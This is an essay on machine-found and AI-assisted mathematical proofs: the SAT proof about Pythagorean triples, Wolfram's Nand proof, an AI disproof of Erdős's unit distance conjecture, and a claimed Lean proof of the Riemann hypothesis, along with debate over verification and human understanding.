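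1. Put 1 in group A.
2. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 has to go in B.
3. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 has to go in A.
4. Since 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 has to go in B.
5. Now 1 + 4 = 5 rules out A for the number 5, and 2 + 3 = 5 rules out B.

Heule and colleagues proved by computer that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be divided into two groups, A and B, without putting all three numbers of some Pythagorean triple in the same group. There are about 10^2355 ways to divide them, and a search usually has to guess where a number goes. The researchers wrote this as a satisfiability problem, with one variable for each number and two conditions for each triple (not all three in A, not all three in B). One program fixed the groups of a few well-chosen numbers at a time until it had split the problem into about a million cases. A second program worked through the cases and added a new condition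 whenever it reached a dead end. This took 800 processor cores about two days. The full proof came to almost 200 terabytes, and the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it.

The square of 7,825 is the sum of two squares in seven ways, including 625² + 7800² and 5180² + 5865². So in every acceptable division of the smaller numbers into groups A and B, one of these seven pairs must lie entirely in A and another entirely in B. The proof's only explanation for this is that a million cases failed. It also doesn't help with three groups, which would need a new and much larger computation. By contrast, Issai Schur's 1916 proof that no finite number of groups is enough for a + b = c fits on a page.

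People did learn something about searching from the 200-terabyte proof. In 2017, Heule used the same way of splitting cases to show that the whole numbers from 1 to 160 can be divided into five groups so that no group contains a, b and c with a + b = c, but the numbers from 1 to 161 cannot. That proof takes up two petabytes.

### Wolfram's challenge

Even a fairly short machine proof can be hard to understand. The machine proof that a single Nand equation yields all of propositional logic has only 307 steps, and Stephen Wolfram fitted a version of it on two pages of a book in tiny type. In 2025 he publicly challenged people to understand it, meaning that a person could follow and reproduce the proof, ideally with the "aha!" feeling that people get from a good proof of Pythagoras's theorem.

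Wolfram tried to understand the proof but only got as far as describing it. Much of the work is done once the proof reaches p·q = q·p, after 104 steps. The intermediate equations grow and then shrink on the way there, and the longest in the whole proof has 60 symbols. A few of these equations are used to prove many later ones, so they are the natural candidates for ideas to name and remember. Apart from p·q = q·p, none of these few seems to have appeared in the mathematical literature before.

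One could still name the pieces of the proof and memorize them, but Wolfram sees little point in that unless the pieces are useful elsewhere. That seems to me the right standard, and it is stricter than being able to follow each step. Anyone with patience can check the 307 substitutions, but nobody has found an idea in them that would have led a person to the proof or that helps with another theorem.

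### The unit distance problem

An AI disproof from May 2026 went very differently. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many pairs at the same distance, because many of its steps have the same length. Since 5 = 1² + 2², there are 8 grid steps of length √5. There are 16 of length √65, where 65 = 5 × 13, and 32 of length √1105, where 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17. Each further prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number. One can then shrink the grid until the chosen length is 1.

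The doubling comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. There 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and each prime that splits this way gives a choice between two factors. But the primes get larger, and the grid has to grow to fit the longer steps, so the number of pairs grows faster than n but more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does better.

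OpenAI's model found arrangements that reach n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ. Its construction keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system instead. In a system that needs more coordinates, the same prime can split into more factors, so the number of choices multiplies with each added coordinate, as does the number of points. If, to use invented figures, d coordinates give 2^d choices and require 1024^d points, then each point has about n^0.1 others at distance 1, however large d is. This works only if the members of the number systems don't thin out too quickly as d grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to obtain suitable systems.

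Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and other mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter account of it within weeks. Besides learning that the conjecture was false, they found that Erdős's grid is the simplest member of a family and that a sixty-year-old tool from number theory matters in plane geometry. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians involved, then showed that δ can be 0.014, a value the model's proof had not given.

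The disproof was easy to understand partly because it was short and number theorists already knew its components. That makes it a good example of what Bessis calls the Overhang, but a poor guide to how well people will understand a long proof.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the primes are spread. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and the standard estimate of that count is off by about 223 million. The hypothesis implies that the error is at most about 18 billion, with a similar limit at every other size. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He conjectured that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is ½ (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

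On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note announcing a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which concerns primes in sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines in total, with no accompanying paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human has read the archive. She expects it to contain new links between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are.

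The outline, at least, is clear. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), describes one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that follow from it. In simplified form:

1. Take a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to x, and subtract its expected value.
2. Prove that certain combinations of such sums stay below about x^½ throughout long stretches of x. This is the hard estimate.
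3. A zero with real part β greater than ½ would make the sums swing up and down by about x^β. Something that swings cannot always stay below a low ceiling, so there is no such zero.
4. The zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none on the other side either.

For step 2 the proof uses chains of about √x theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

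Mathematicians soon worked out the other steps. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, posted a guide in the style of classical number theory, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On 2 December Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation that assumes a bound only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. The sum runs over inert primes, which are primes that do not split in a larger number system, such as 3 in the Gaussian integers. Two weeks after the announcement, these accounts explained why the estimate implies the hypothesis but not why the estimate holds.

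Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

### What the checking guarantees

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote. Does the formal statement match the intended one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not another? Does it avoid exploiting a bug in Lean?

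A machine alone cannot settle whether a formal statement says what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the false statement. It is worse when a faulty definition describes objects that do not exist, because every claim about "all such objects" is then true, and a prover can establish it without doing any of the intended mathematics.

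The longer the definitions, the harder it is to check that a formal statement means what was intended. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem.

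For the Riemann hypothesis, the first question was unusually easy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement for Mathlib more than a year earlier, when there was no proof to tailor it to. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, and Mathlib assigns one only because Lean requires it.

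The other checks took about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the archive, and two independent tools confirmed that its theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This leaves very little doubt that the hypothesis is true.

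None of this shows that an argument written in ordinary prose is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof published with it. Someone who studies a written proof like this one may be learning an argument that no program has checked. Alpöge's archive avoids the problem only because there was no written proof.

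### What the bare result is worth

A proof that nobody has understood can still be useful. Pagel notes that mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for primes is fast, but its guarantee depends on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, under this hypothesis, testing a number n only requires repeating one simple check for every base up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 bases for a 100-digit number. The archive made that guarantee unconditional without anyone having to read the proof.

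Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says he cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. By that measure, the archive provides nearly everything one could want. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Their definition captures what mathematicians usually hope to get from a proof, but Miller's test would be just as reliable if the archive's contents were not called proofs. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to value.

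Leslie Ann Goldberg, a theoretical computer scientist at Oxford, complains in *Mathematics and AI* that AI systems are solving major open problems "without adding any understanding", and gives three reasons. Some solutions are only an answer, with nothing to learn from. Others are formal proofs, which she compares to walking directions that specify every footstep and pebble, so that the walker arrives without having learned the route. There are also too many results for people to absorb.

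Her main example of a bare answer, the Jacobian counterexample, is weaker than she suggests, because Tao found an explanation of why it works, though he was not completely satisfied with it. The unit distance disproof also taught people a good deal. In both cases people supplied the understanding soon after the solution appeared. Her point about the number of results is harder to answer. If a team of experts needed two weeks to digest each of OpenAI's 372 results, it would need more than 14 years to digest them all.

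It is also unclear who should explain such a proof. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps are new and which are well known, and that OpenAI failed to do so. Incentives now work against this duty, because people can get credit for a theorem before explaining it. Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that people were using Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in an explainable way.

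Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving good explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received. Tao similarly thinks that mathematicians had used open problems as a proxy for understanding and should now give that proxy less weight, and Goldberg mostly agrees. Tao and Tanya Klowden, in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), describe AI as the latest in a long line of tools for creating, organising and spreading ideas, and argue that its use must stay centred on people.

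Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were. The Euler proof was readable, the Navier–Stokes paper had a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

### Whether machines can do the digesting

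If AI can write 17 million lines, it can perhaps also explain them. The best evidence so far is the rewriting of the archive itself. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes how volunteers first tried to shrink the archive by deleting code that the final theorem did not use. They could remove at most about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. Then on 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, released a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines, a reduction of more than 99%. Jay roughly estimates that this equals fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. That is still very long, but a group of specialists could read it.

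So the archive was long mostly because of how Claude first wrote it, not because of the theorem. Five days of work with AI removed most of that length. Rubinstein's guide is further evidence, since he wrote it with three AI systems and its first 164 pages appeared the day after the announcement.

AI has also helped people read human work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI, and another expert had already spent months on it. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in the draft, and Vakil noted this in an update.

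But shortening a proof and finding errors in it are the parts of digesting it that can be checked. Rubinstein's group confirmed that the short version proves the same five theorems, and six checking programs accepted it, so nobody had to trust Claude's rewriting. There is no such test for an explanation. Sernau's team also released a more readable edition with about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the short version. Even with this help, the written accounts from early December still lacked a proof of the hard estimate.

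Readers can still test an explanation on a problem whose answer is already known. Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, proposed something similar in October. Recent arguments had ruled out Siegel zeros, a particular kind of exception to the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Tao suggested using AI to explore those arguments through an older question, whether a certain list of nine number systems has a tenth member. Mathematicians settled decades ago that it does not, so the only thing to gain from the challenge is a better understanding of the arguments.
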